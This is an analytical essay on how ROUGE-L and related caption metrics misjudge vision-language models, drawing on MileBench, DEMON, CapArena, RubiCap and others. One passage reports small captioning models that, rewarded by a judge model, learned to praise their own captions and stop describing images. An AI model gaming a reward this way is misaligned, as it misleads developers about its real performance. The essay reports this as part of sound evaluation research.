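Cheetor was close to guessing on multiple choice, yet it appeared to describe differences between images better than GPT-4o. Across the 26 datasets in the main, "realistic" part of MileBench, GPT-4o beat Cheetor on all 22 that use accuracy but lost to it on all four that use ROUGE-L. OpenFlamingo, another open model with multiple-choice results near chance, also beat GPT-4o on relation inference, with a score of 16.2.

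### Why the weaker model may have scored higher

**Answer length** is the most obvious suspect. The prompt was "What's the difference between 2 images?", with no request to be brief, and models could write up to 512 tokens. Song and colleagues print two wrong answers to the parking-lot question. One model denied that there was any difference, and the other described the parking lot at length. Here are their scores, calculated with β = 1, next to an invented answer that is correct:

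| Answer | Correct? | Words | LCS | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no existence of any difference in the images. | no | 10 | 2 | 0.22 |
| (three sentences about parked cars and a building) | no | 53 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Two people are visible only in the first picture. | yes | 9 | 2 | 0.24 |

The short wrong answer scores more than twice as high as the long one and nearly as high as the correct one. Length also limits a good answer's score. If the reference has 7.5 words, the average for edit requests, a 60-word answer can't score above 0.22 even if it contains the whole reference. GPT-4o's score of 7.6 out of 100 on edit requests is consistent with long answers, but Song and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so this is an inference. It also assumes that their program reports an F-score, since a score based on recall alone would favor long answers.

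**The style of the references** probably matters too. The basic model from 2019 scored 34.66 on Image Editing Request, more than four times GPT-4o's score. Its advantage was that it had been trained on the dataset's own instructions, so it wrote short commands that began with words like "remove". It was probably no better at identifying the edits, since in most cases raters thought neither its caption nor the full model's was good. The two tests used different samples and perhaps different numbers of references, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

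To check whether models had memorized the benchmark, Song and colleagues shuffled the options and paraphrased the reference answers. Cheetor's overall score went from 25.4 to 25.3, which suggests that scores don't depend strongly on exact wording, since a fall of 5 points in relation inference alone would have lowered the overall score by about 0.6. But random gains on the shuffled questions could have offset such a fall, and light paraphrasing may have kept the references short and simple, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage from style.

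**Training on a similar task** is the best-documented difference. Li and colleagues made about 64,000 edited images by changing, swapping, deleting or adding an object that the model tended to overlook. They trained Cheetor to describe each edit with the prompt "Describe the difference between the images", which is almost the same question MileBench later used.

In their own tests on DEMON, the model scored 19.12 on relation inference without the edited images and 25.90 with them, the largest gain in any category. Accuracy also rose in the multiple-choice categories, for example from 42.53 to 48.60 on questions that need knowledge, so the training taught the model more than a way of phrasing differences. Even without the edited images, the model scored well above the others in the comparison on relation inference, none of which passed 13.85. When the researchers gave the same training to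 a variant of another model, InstructBLIP, its relation score rose only from 11.02 to 12.78.

Most of Cheetor's lead on DEMON came from a single dataset, CLEVR-Change, where it scored 41.60 and the next-best model scored 15.52. On Spot-the-Diff, Cheetor nearly tied with InstructBLIP, at 20.01 to 19.71. Its advantage was mostly confined to artificial scenes with few objects and few ways to describe a change, so it looks more like a good fit to one kind of data than a general ability to compare images. MileBench recorded 29.0 for Cheetor on CLEVR-Change, so a different prompt, sample, model version or scoring program was enough to change the result by 12.6 points.

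Refusals may have lowered some scores. Song and colleagues show a case in which GPT-4V, a model related to GPT-4o, declined to name the next step of a chore, but they don't say how often this happened.

Training on image differences can't easily explain why Cheetor also beat GPT-4o on ALFRED, where the task is to name the next step. Short answers in a plain style could explain all four results, so they are the most likely main cause. Cheetor may still have detected some differences that GPT-4o missed. Reading a few dozen answers from each model next to the images would have done much to settle the question.

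### Averaging unlike scores

MileBench's headline score for GPT-4o is 60.3, the plain average of nine task scores:

$$\frac{480.0 + 15.3 + 47.2}{9} = 60.3$$

The 480.0 is the sum of seven accuracies, each a percentage of questions answered correctly. The 15.3 is an average overlap between sentences, and the 47.2, for dialogue, is the average of an accuracy and a ROUGE-L score. Because the resulting 60.3 combines these different measures, it has no unit and isn't the percentage of questions GPT-4o answered correctly.

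The average also has no meaningful maximum. Song and colleagues remark that GPT-4o falls short of a perfect 100%, but even a model that made no mistakes would score below 100%. Suppose a model answers every multiple-choice question correctly and writes sentences that overlap with the references as much as a person's would, for a ROUGE-L score of about 40. It would get 100 on seven tasks, 40 on relation inference and 70 on dialogue, for an average of 90.

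Averaging can also change the order of models. Cheetor has a higher overall score than ALLaVA-Longer, another small model, by 25.4 to 24.7, but ALLaVA-Longer leads by 26.3 to 25.8 when relation inference is excluded. In the dialogue category, Google's Gemini 1.0 narrowly beat GPT-4o, by 47.8 to 47.2. Gemini's accuracy was much lower (54.5 compared with 70.0), but its ROUGE-L score was much higher (41.1 compared with 24.4). A plain average gives a point of ROUGE-L the same weight as a point of accuracy, which may not be appropriate.

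Weighting the tasks equally doesn't give them equal influence on the ranking. Across the 22 models, scores run from 4.7 to 21.9 on relation inference and from 7.3 to 85.3 on the knowledge questions, so the knowledge questions affect the ranking far more. Song and colleagues attribute the narrow range of relation scores to the difficulty of the task. But ROUGE-L could produce the same narrow range even if the models differed a lot, because nearly any English sentence gets some credit and almost none gets full credit.

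### A stock sentence as the floor

MileBench also prints what random guessing would score, and for relation inference it gives 0. (The row has other problems. The entries for dialogue and for understanding space seem to have changed places, and the overall figure of 22.3 doesn't match the average of the nine entries, which is 20.9.)

An answer gets a ROUGE-L score of zero only if it shares no words with the reference. Hardly any real sentence scores zero, since most contain "the" or "a". A fairer baseline is the score from giving the same sentence for every image pair, much as always answering "yes" gives a baseline for short-answer questions.

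The next table uses four invented edit requests to test this. The stock answer is "remove the background" for all four, which is always wrong. The other answers are all correct, but written in the descriptive style of a chat assistant.

| Reference | Stock answer | Correct answer in another style | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| remove the people from the picture | 0.44 | the people in the first image are gone in the second | 0.35 |
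| make the picture brighter | 0.29 | the second image is brighter than the first one | 0.31 |
| add a hat to the man | 0.22 | in the second image the man is wearing a hat | 0.25 |
| crop the photo | 0.33 | the second image shows a smaller part of the scene | 0.15 |
| **Average** | **0.32** | | **0.27** |

These four made-up examples show that a stock answer written without any image can score well above zero, and even higher than a correct model. They can't show what a stock answer would score on the real datasets. If a stock sentence scored 20 on MileBench's relation tasks, only one of the 22 models, Cheetor, would have scored higher.

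This baseline takes very little computation. It uses the sentence from the training or validation references that has the highest average ROUGE-L against the others, and scores it on the test set with the same program and references as the models. Choosing the sentence from the test references would make the baseline score slightly too high. A second baseline gives each image pair the caption that the model generated for a different pair. This keeps the length and style of the model's captions but removes their connection to the images, so the difference from the normal score shows how much of the overlap depends on the images.

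With a floor and a human score, one can place a model between them, as with the correction for guessing in multiple choice:

$$\text{relative score} = \frac{\text{model} - \text{floor}}{\text{human} - \text{floor}}$$

If the floor on Image Editing Request were also 32, the 2019 model's 37.25 would be 40% of the way from the stock sentence's score to the human score of 45. The model looks much closer to human performance on the raw scores, where 37.25 is 83% of 45. The relative score is easier to interpret, but it still measures overlap, so the Spot-the-Diff model would get about 100% despite its bad captions.

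### ROUGE-L in recent benchmarks

Researchers still use these benchmarks and ROUGE-L. *Unified Generative and Discriminative Training for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested a new training method on DEMON. *MEDA* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used MileBench to test a method for compressing the intermediate results that a model stores for every token, which take up a lot of memory when the prompt is long. The test compares the same model with and without compression, which suits ROUGE-L better than comparing different models. LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 18.7 on relation inference with everything stored. With about a tenth of the storage, it scored 17.8 under MEDA and between 15.0 and 17.2 under four other methods.

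These are all versions of one model, so their answers are probably similar in length and style, and lower overlap is more likely to reflect lost information. Full storage also has the highest accuracy on the knowledge questions, followed by MEDA and then the other methods. The score of 18.7 is less informative by itself, because Song and colleagues had measured 9.9 for LLaVA-1.6-7B, which is another name for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, although the two papers may have used different releases.

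Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *RRS-10K*, report ROUGE-L for a much newer set of models. Their benchmark has 10,738 satellite and aerial images of military sites, with multiple-choice questions and a captioning task. They score the captions by BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning. Five of the 43 models show how little these scores have to do with the rest of the benchmark:

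| Model | Benchmark average | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.43 | 4.99 | 84.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.04 | 20.10 | 59.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 44.15 | 22.55 | 90.35 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 4.61 | 19.18 | 89.06 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 3.73 | 0.22 | 75.68 |

Gemini-3-Flash has the best average but one of the lowest ROUGE-L scores, probably because its captions were very short or were cut off. Its BERTScore precision was 89.29 but its recall was only 80.84, which would fit captions whose words were suitable but which left out much of the reference. ROUGE-L also penalizes answers that are too long, which may have hurt the strongest model in MileBench.

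DeepSeek-OCR, a model for reading documents, gets about the same ROUGE-L score as GPT-5.4 although its benchmark average is close to zero. It scored exactly 0 on several multiple-choice tasks, where guessing would have earned some points, so it probably failed to return option letters. We therefore can't conclude from its low average that it understands nothing and that 19 is the ROUGE-L floor. Its captions may be reasonable. A stock-sentence baseline would help to show whether they are, but Lai and colleagues don't give one.

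Style doesn't fully explain these results. GPT-5.4 scored lower than a model with 2 billion parameters, even though it drafted the benchmark's annotations, which experts then reviewed. Given that role, one might have expected its captions to resemble the references more than other models' captions did.

Lai and colleagues report BERTScore next to the accuracies in their main results, in a column headed "Image Description". Because nearly all the models score around 90, they conclude that the ability to describe images roughly "has become relatively mature". But PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 still gets 75.68 with captions that share almost no words with the references, and GPT-5.4 scores lowest, perhaps because of a different BERTScore setting. A BERTScore of 90 may therefore be only a little above the metric's floor, whereas 90% accuracy on four-option questions is far above chance.

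## Where comparing sentences with references fails

ROUGE-L doesn't use the image, so it scores correct answers too low when they differ from the reference sentences and false answers too high when they resemble them. Most of the failures below affect other overlap metrics too.

### Correct paraphrases lose credit

*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) quotes two captions that people wrote for the same COCO photograph, "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it." They mean almost the same thing but share no words, so ROUGE-L scores one against the other at 0. Stemming wouldn't help, because "veggies" and "vegetables" have different stems.

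Most paraphrases share a few words with the reference, so they usually lose only part of the credit. Human captions on COCO average a ROUGE-L of 0.484 when scored against five references. Few of these captions can be half wrong, so most of the lost credit must come from differences in wording and in what the captions mention.

Metrics that compare captions with references also have trouble ranking two correct captions. In the Pascal-50S dataset, 48 people judged each pair of captions. When both captions were correct and written by people, ROUGE-L gave the higher score to the one most judges preferred 61.7% of the time in Anderson and colleagues' test, where guessing would give 50%. METEOR, which accepts synonyms, did so 64.0% of the time. Some of these pairs may be so close that the majority's choice means little, in which case no metric could get near 100%.

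### A single wrong word costs little

Anderson and colleagues' other example shows the opposite problem. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" describe very different pictures, but their ROUGE-L score is 0.63, largely because both contain "standing on top of a".

An error in one word costs only one match in the LCS, however important the word is. Suppose the reference is "the two people on the left are gone". These invented candidates each contain one mistake, except the last, which is correct:

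| Candidate | Error | ROUGE-L (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| the two cars on the left are gone | object | 0.88 |
| the three people on the left are gone | number | 0.88 |
| the two people on the right are gone | direction | 0.88 |
| the two people on the left are not gone | negation | 0.94 |
| both pedestrians on the left have disappeared | none | 0.40 |

Negation is the error ROUGE-L penalizes least, because adding "not" doesn't replace any of the reference words. All eight still match, and the score drops only because the candidate has one extra word.

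Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, measured how often metrics miss a wrong object. They used FOIL, a dataset of COCO captions with one noun phrase swapped for a plausible but false one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". For each of 32,000 images, they checked whether a metric scored the true caption above the false one, with the image's other captions as references. ROUGE-L scored the true caption higher 71.7% of the time with one reference and 79.3% with four. CIDEr, which gives rare words more weight, reached 82.5% and 90.6%. People agree about 92% of the time on a similar task.

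Comparing a caption with a reference can reveal the false noun only if the reference contains the true one. If the reference calls the motorcycle a "bike", or doesn't mention it, the two captions will usually get the same score. If ROUGE-L never scored the false caption higher and ties were broken at random, an accuracy of 71.7% would mean that the captions tied in 57% of cases.

Captions that are wrong throughout are much easier to catch. On the Pascal-50S pairs with one correct and one incorrect human caption, ROUGE-L scored the correct one higher 95.3% of the time.

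### Length and style change the score

ROUGE-L's penalty for long answers was already visible in the short captions of 2015. Anderson and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings of captions from people and from the 15 systems in that year's COCO captioning challenge. They used Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. ROUGE-L had a correlation of −0.55 with how detailed people found the captions, so systems with more detailed captions tended to score lower.

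Researchers sometimes dealt with this by excluding wordy systems. *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (Fang, Deng and colleagues, 2014) left Baby Talk out of its BLEU and METEOR comparison because Baby Talk wrote several sentences per image.

Longer references reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) tested a small captioning model, CapRL-3B, on images with long, detailed reference captions. It scored 18.46 on ROUGE-L, below the 21.76 of the model it was trained from, but GPT-4.1, acting as judge, preferred CapRL-3B's captions 59.4% of the time. On a second set of images, CapRL-3B again had the lower ROUGE-L score, and the judge preferred its captions only 45.4% of the time. A drop of about three or four points in ROUGE-L was therefore not a reliable sign of which model's captions the judge preferred.

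On both sets, CapRL-3B scored lower on BLEU but higher on METEOR, which gives more weight to recall. Longer captions would produce that pattern, but other differences in style could too, and Huang and colleagues don't give the lengths of these captions.

### References leave out true details

No caption mentions everything in a picture. Suppose a photograph shows a dog on the grass beside a red ball, and the reference is "a dog lies on the grass". The candidate "a dog lies on the grass next to a red ball" scores 0.71, while a copy of the reference scores 1. The longer candidate would also score 0.71 if there were no ball. ROUGE-L can't distinguish a detail that the annotator left out from one that isn't in the picture.

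This matters more now that models can notice things annotators miss. In *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025), people compared more than 6,000 pairs of detailed captions from 14 models and from human writers. GPT-4o's captions did about as well as the human ones or better. The researchers also found that expert annotators sometimes overlooked details that GPT-4o described. If those human captions were used as references, GPT-4o would lose points for each such detail.

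One remedy is to use more thorough references. The benchmark in *Painting with Words* (2025) has 400 images, each with a very detailed description that human annotators produced using machine-written drafts. These references cover more of each picture, but they are expensive to write and make a short, correct caption look incomplete.

### References contain errors

Anderson and colleagues show a COCO image with the reference caption "two woman are sitting at a table". Against that reference alone, a model that repeats the grammatical mistake gets a ROUGE-L score of 1, while one that writes "two women are sitting at a table" gets 0.86. Adding more references only partly helps. With all five of the image's captions and the COCO server's scoring rule, the correct sentence scores 0.92 and the faulty one still scores 1.

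A false statement in a reference does more harm than a grammatical mistake, because a model scores higher for being wrong about the image. Luo and colleagues found that GQA accepts some wrong answers, which suggests that such errors aren't rare, and caption references are checked less than most answer keys.

Huang and colleagues' results provide indirect evidence about captions. The references in one of their datasets, PixMoCap, are based on three annotators' spoken descriptions, which a language model tidied up. GPT-4.1 preferred the captions of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to these references in 54% of comparisons. A reference can lose because it is incomplete or badly written, so this figure doesn't measure how often the references are wrong. But it does mean that making the model's caption more like the reference would often not have improved it.

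### Agreement with people on short captions

Two groups, each introducing its own metric, measured how often these failures lead to the wrong verdict. Anderson and colleagues introduced SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions. Hessel and colleagues introduced CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the image. The COCO column below shows Anderson and colleagues' results for whole systems, and the other columns show Hessel and colleagues' results for single captions.

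| Metric | COCO 2015 systems (Pearson) | Flickr8K-Expert (tau) | Flickr8K-CF (tau) | Composite (tau) | Pascal-50S (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 72.6% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 78.1% |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 80.1% |
| CIDEr | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 79.6% |
| SPICE | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 78.7% |
| CLIPScore | not given | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 80.7% |

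For single captions, ROUGE-L is next to last in every column. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.32 means that the metric orders about 66% of caption pairs as people do. Anderson and colleagues also found a tau of 0.73 between the human raters of Flickr8K, which by the same conversion means they agreed on about 87% of pairs.

Even these modest figures may overstate how well the metrics work. The Flickr8K candidates are human captions that a retrieval system matched to images, often wrongly, so much of the test is spotting captions that belong to other images. The Pascal-50S judges decided which of two captions was closer to a reference sentence, without seeing the image. That is nearly the same task that an overlap metric performs. The Pascal-50S pairs most relevant to a developer are those in which models wrote both captions. On these, ROUGE-L's accuracy fell to 61.2%, compared with 68.3%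 for SPICE and 70.4% for CLIPScore.

The two papers' figures don't always match. BLEU-4's tau on the Flickr8K expert ratings is 0.14 in Anderson and colleagues' paper and 0.31 in Hessel and colleagues'. Different treatments of ties probably explain much of the difference, since BLEU-4 gives many short captions a score of 0.

**Ranking systems.** SPICE ranked systems better than it ranked single captions, as one would expect, since averaging over many captions should cancel random errors. But ROUGE-L's correlation with overall quality, the share of a system's captions that people judged as good as a human caption or better, was only 0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. ROUGE-L followed correctness fairly well, with a correlation of 0.65, but its correlation of −0.55 with detail probably canceled much of that out.

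These system-level figures are based on only 16 data points, one of which is the human captions. People rated those highest, and SPICE was the only metric in the comparison that also ranked them first. METEOR ranked them fourth and CIDEr seventh. The gap between SPICE and the other metrics may depend heavily on that one point. Hessel and colleagues, who had 12 data points from the same challenge, also doubted that so few could support firm conclusions.

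### A system that outscored people

Comparing a system's scores with human scores can be misleading. On the COCO server, for example, Fang and colleagues' captioning system matched or beat human captions on 12 of 14 metrics. Its ROUGE-L score was 0.519 with five references, compared with 0.484 for people, and 0.662 with forty, compared with 0.626. It scored below people only on METEOR, with both five and forty references.

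The researchers then showed people an image with two captions, one from the system and one from a human, and asked which was better. Five people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The system's caption was better in 7.8% of cases and equally good in 26.2%, so it was at least as good as the human caption only 34% of the time. (This comparison used a different part of COCO from the server's test set, but that can't explain so large a gap.)

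Two things help explain the result. The researchers had tuned how the system chose its final sentence from many candidates to raise BLEU, an advantage the human captions didn't have. The system also missed facts that have little effect on overlap. When Anderson and colleagues later scored only the number words in captions, people got 0.095 and Fang and colleagues' system got 0.033, the highest score among the 15 entries. On colors, the system scored slightly higher than people.

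### Long captions from current models

Most captions in those studies have about ten words. Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on detailed captions from modern models, using their human votes as the standard. They measured how often each metric agreed with people on individual pairs, counting ties. They also used Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks, to measure how well each metric ranked the models.

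| Scorer | Agreement on single pairs | Ranking of models (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.325 | −0.574 |
| CIDEr | 0.384 | −0.279 |
| SPICE | 0.417 | 0.275 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.474 | 0.424 |
| METEOR | 0.576 | 0.785 |
| Prefer the longer caption | 0.585 | 0.710 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.628 | 0.930 |
| Another person | 0.683 | not given |

The metrics ranked differently on long captions than on short ones. CLIPScore, the best on short captions, came last and ranked the models almost backwards. BLEU-4, previously the worst, beat CIDEr and SPICE. CLIPScore did badly partly because its underlying model accepts at most 77 tokens, which cuts off the end of a long caption.

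On single pairs, METEOR agreed with people slightly less often than a rule that always prefers the longer caption and uses neither the image nor the words. Much of METEOR's success may therefore come from its tendency to favor longer captions. Its estimates of models' win rates were also off by 8.2 percentage points on average, too high for some models and too low for others, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4o.

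For *VELA*, Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025) collected 32,246 human ratings of captions that average more than 100 words. Raters gave each caption separate scores for how much of the image it covers and how accurate it is. On the two test sets, BLEU had a tau of 0.29 and 0.32 with coverage, but only 0.02 and −0.10 with accuracy. BLEU's weak correlation with accuracy would make sense if a single wrong word lowers its score only slightly. GPT-4o, without references, reached 0.54 and 0.44 for coverage and 0.37 for accuracy on both sets. CIDEr was close to zero for both qualities. CLIPScore had a tau of about 0.2 for accuracy, better than in Cheng and colleagues' study, so the new ranking of metrics also varies between studies.

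Neither study's main comparison includes ROUGE-L, but *GroundCap* (2025), a dataset of captions whose phrases are linked to objects in the image, does report it. The strongest correlation between any of its seven metrics and human ratings was −0.20, between ROUGE-L and the accuracy of the description. This correlation is weak and negative, so descriptions with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be rated slightly less accurate. ROUGE-L probably shares BLEU's problems on long captions, but BLEU's exact figures don't apply to it.

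### Overlap scores as training targets

A developer can raise a model's score by training the model to maximize it, as researchers have long done with CIDEr. In self-critical training, the model generates a caption by sampling, and the training algorithm compares its CIDEr score with that of the caption the model would write by default. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to write captions that beat the default. One of the captioners that Hessel and colleagues used came from a 2018 project that trained it this way.

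Training a model to maximize a metric exploits the metric's flaws, such as CIDEr's high scores for stock phrases, which led Tan and colleagues to reject it. Anderson and colleagues warn that overlap metrics and their own metric both assume that captions are well formed. ROUGE-L, for example, gives "remove the people from the" a score of 0.91 against "remove the people from the picture", so a model gains little by finishing the sentence.

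Recent work uses ROUGE as a reward in reinforcement learning. The usual algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to one question, scores each one, and makes the above-average answers more likely. Exact match can supply the score for multiple-choice questions, but free-form answers need another metric.

In *Video-R1*, Feng, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos and images. For free-form answers, the reward was the average of ROUGE-1 (shared single words), ROUGE-2 (shared two-word sequences) and ROUGE-L. With 16 video frames per question, the model improved from 57.4% to 62.7% on MVBench and from 27.7% to 34.6% on VSI-Bench.

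We can learn little from these gains about ROUGE as a reward. Most of the training questions had answers that a program could check exactly, and free-form questions were only part of the rest. Feng and colleagues tested what happened when they removed the image data, the reward for using the order of events, or the first stage of training, but they did not test removing the ROUGE reward.

The method also needs to know which answers are correct, because correct ones can earn a bonus. For free-form answers, Feng and colleagues suggest a cutoff score such as 0.5. With the usual reference about removing the people, "remove all the people" would fail because it averages 0.48 on the three ROUGE scores, while the false "remove the text from the picture" would pass with an average of 0.76.

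*VideoKR* (2026) similarly uses exact match for multiple-choice questions and ROUGE for open-ended ones. This accuracy score makes up 90% of the reward, and correct formatting makes up the other 10%. The reward for an open-ended answer therefore depends almost entirely on how much its wording overlaps with one reference answer.

Huang and colleagues directly tested ROUGE-L as a reward. They trained three sizes of Qwen model on 50,000 images from PixMoCap and, separately, on 50,000 from DenseFusion, whose references come from GPT-4V. GPT-4.1 then compared each trained model's captions with those of the same model before training.

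| Model | Training images | ROUGE-L before | ROUGE-L after | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | PixMoCap | 23.18 | 24.71 | 59.6% |
| 7B | DenseFusion | 27.25 | 28.90 | 58.4% |
| 3B | PixMoCap | 21.76 | 24.31 | 54.0% |
| 3B | DenseFusion | 25.73 | 28.68 | 50.8% |
| 2B | PixMoCap | 22.14 | 23.97 | 52.2% |
| 2B | DenseFusion | 26.96 | 28.06 | 40.8% |

ROUGE-L, the training score, rose in all six cases, but the captions didn't always improve. With 500 test images, the margin of error on a win rate is about 4.4 points. Given that margin, both 7B models got better, the 2B model trained on DenseFusion got worse, and the other three results are compatible with no change. One of those three had the largest rise in ROUGE-L, almost three points.

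Rewarding a model for its judge's approval also has side effects. Huang and colleagues also tried a reward in which a small vision-language model compared each caption with the reference and graded it from 0 to 10. On PixMoCap, the 3B and 2B models learned to praise their own captions instead of describing the image. They earned high rewards, but GPT-4.1 preferred their captions to the untrained models' only 7.8% and 9.0% of the time. The ROUGE-L reward never caused such a collapse. A judge that checked specific facts about each image produced the best results, with win rates of 61.6% to 70.8% on PixMoCap.

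### When an overlap score is good enough

Overlap scores can still help detect when a model has collapsed during training. The collapsed models' ROUGE-L scores fell to 7.27 and 12.03, from about 22 before training. ROUGE-L takes little compute and wasn't used in the training, so tracking it would have revealed the collapse at once, while the judge that supplied the reward was wrongly giving the outputs high scores.

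The most obvious advantage of comparing sentences with references is speed. Matsuda and colleagues measured 0.46 milliseconds per caption for BLEU and about 1,900 for GPT-4o. Scoring 10,000 captions one after another would therefore take about five seconds with BLEU and more than five hours with GPT-4o. ROUGE-L needs similarly little computation, so a developer can run it on every saved version of a model.

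Overlap scores also stay repeatable for years, whereas a company may change or withdraw a model used as a judge. If a ROUGE-L score looks odd, anyone can list the matched words and see why. A judge model can generate an explanation for its verdict, but the explanation may not give the real reason.

These advantages matter only if the score follows quality closely enough for the decision at hand. That is most plausible under the following conditions:

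- **There are few good ways to word the answer.** References should be short and formulaic, such as "the small red cube has moved", and people's own answers should overlap strongly with one another.
- **The candidates are alike in length and style.** Versions of one model with the same prompt usually are. Models from different companies usually aren't.
- **Nobody has trained or tuned the systems on the score,** or on a close relative of it.
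- **Small errors are rare or unimportant.** If left and right matter, or two and three, the evaluation needs a separate check for them.

Fang and colleagues' results support using overlap scores to compare versions of one system, but not to judge how good the system is. People judged the captions from four versions to be at least as good as human captions 12.3%, 20.8%, 23.3% and 34.0% of the time. The versions' BLEU scores followed the same order, at 16.9, 20.1, 21.1 and 25.7. But human captions scored 19.3, lower than three of the four versions.

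Huang and colleagues' five versions of the 7B model on PixMoCap, the untrained model and four trained with different rewards, don't fit the pattern. ROUGE-L and GPT-4.1 scores put five of the ten pairs in the same order and five in the opposite order, giving a tau of 0. Without the version trained on ROUGE-L, the order matches for four of six pairs. These captions are long and free-form, and the rewards probably changed their style, so a common starting point wasn't enough to make the scores comparable.

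ROUGE-L is safer to use for changes that leave a model's style alone, such as the compressed storage in the previous section. Even there, a large fall is better evidence than a small rise, because a ten-point fall nearly always means that something in the output has changed and needs checking, while a one-point gain may come from slightly shorter sentences.

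## Using other metrics and model judges

ROUGE-L counts a synonym as a miss, gives "people" no more weight than "the", and does not use the image. Other metrics fix one or another of these faults but usually introduce a new one. A judge model can in principle avoid all three faults, but its errors are harder to predict.

### METEOR and CIDEr

METEOR, which dates from 2005, gives credit for synonyms. It pairs the words of the candidate with those of the reference in rounds: first identical words, then words with the same stem, then words that the dictionary database WordNet lists as synonyms. The paired words give a precision *P* and a recall *R*, and METEOR combines them with nine times as much weight on recall. It then subtracts a penalty for scrambled order. A chunk is a run of paired words that are adjacent and in the same order in both sentences. With *m* paired words in *c* chunks,

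$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^3\right)$$

(Later versions also match short paraphrases and use other weights.)

If the reference is again "remove the people from the picture", METEOR matches all six words of "removed the people from the photo", the first by its stem and the last as a synonym, and gives a score of almost exactly 1. But WordNet lists every sense of a word, including the one in which "picture" is a synonym of "film", so "remove the people from the film" scores just as high.

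Another problem is that METEOR's weight on recall favors longer candidates. Without the order penalty, a candidate that contains the whole reference plus an equal number of extra words scores 0.91, while one with half of the reference's words and nothing else scores 0.53. This helps explain why METEOR behaved so much like a preference for longer captions in *CapArena*.

CIDEr gives more weight to phrases that are specific to the image. A phrase's weight is the number of times it occurs in the caption multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of images in the test set and n is the number whose references contain the phrase. A phrase that occurs in the references for every image therefore has a weight of zero. CIDEr represents each caption as a vector of these weights and computes the cosine similarity between the candidate's vector and each reference's vector. It then averages the similarities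 over the references and over phrase lengths of one to four words.

Suppose the test set has 1,000 images. "The" occurs in the references for all of them, "people" and "text" for 10 each, and every other word for 100. With logarithms to base 10, "the" has a weight of 0, "people" and "text" 2, and the rest 1. The reference's weights are then 1 for "remove", 2 for "people", 1 for "from" and 1 for "picture". For "remove all the people" they are 1, 1 and 2. The single-word part of CIDEr is

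$$\frac{1\times1 + 2\times2}{\sqrt{1+4+1+1}\ \sqrt{1+1+4}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{42}} = 0.77$$

The next table repeats the calculation for other candidates, with words reduced to their stems as in CIDEr's original definition. The ROUGE-L scores don't use stemming.

| Candidate | Correct? | ROUGE-L | METEOR | CIDEr, single words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| removed the people from the photo | yes | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
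| remove all the people | yes | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| remove the text from the picture | no | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| add the people to the picture | no | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Only CIDEr ranks the false sentence about text last, and none of the three metrics accounts for "add" being the opposite of "remove". Counting the longer phrases would also reduce the lead of "remove all the people", which shares only one two-word phrase with the reference.

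CIDEr introduces a new problem because a caption's score depends on the other images in the test set. If half of them had references that mentioned people, the weight of "people" would fall from 2 to 0.3, and the score for "remove all the people" would drop from 0.77 to 0.43, even though neither sentence had changed. CIDEr scores from different test sets, or from a subset and the full set, are therefore not comparable. The usual version also multiplies the result by ten, so scores can exceed 1, and a CIDEr of 1.2 is ordinary.

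### SPICE and BERTScore

SPICE compares the content of two captions and ignores most of their wording. A parser, a program that analyzes a sentence's grammar, turns each caption into a list of objects, attributes and relations. "A brown dog lies on the grass" becomes four entries: dog; grass; dog is brown; dog lies on grass. SPICE then computes the F1 between the two lists, counting WordNet synonyms as matches.

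Against that reference, "a black dog lies on the grass" gets three of four entries right and scores 0.75, compared with 0.86 on ROUGE-L. The difference is modest, but it is easy to see why points were lost, and one can also compute the score for colors or numbers alone.

SPICE depends on the parser, which can misread long or unusual sentences. It suits descriptions better than edit requests. In "remove the people from the picture", the removal is not an object, an attribute or a relation between two objects, so the parser may well drop it. An instruction to add people would then produce nearly the same list of objects, attributes and relations.

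BERTScore replaces the dictionary with a language model, which gives each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the word's meaning and its neighbors. BERTScore pairs each candidate word with the most similar reference word and averages these similarities to get precision. It then pairs each reference word with the most similar candidate word to get recall, and combines the two into an F1 score. "Erase everyone" can therefore get credit against "remove people", even though the phrases share no words and the dictionary may not link them.

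But embeddings can place opposites close together, as the designers of the VQA score feared with "left" and "right". Suppose the similarity is 0.90 between "erase" and "remove", 0.80 between "everyone" and "people", and 0.85 between "add" and "remove". If these are the best matches, "erase everyone" scores 0.85 and the false "add people" scores 0.93. (These similarities are invented.)

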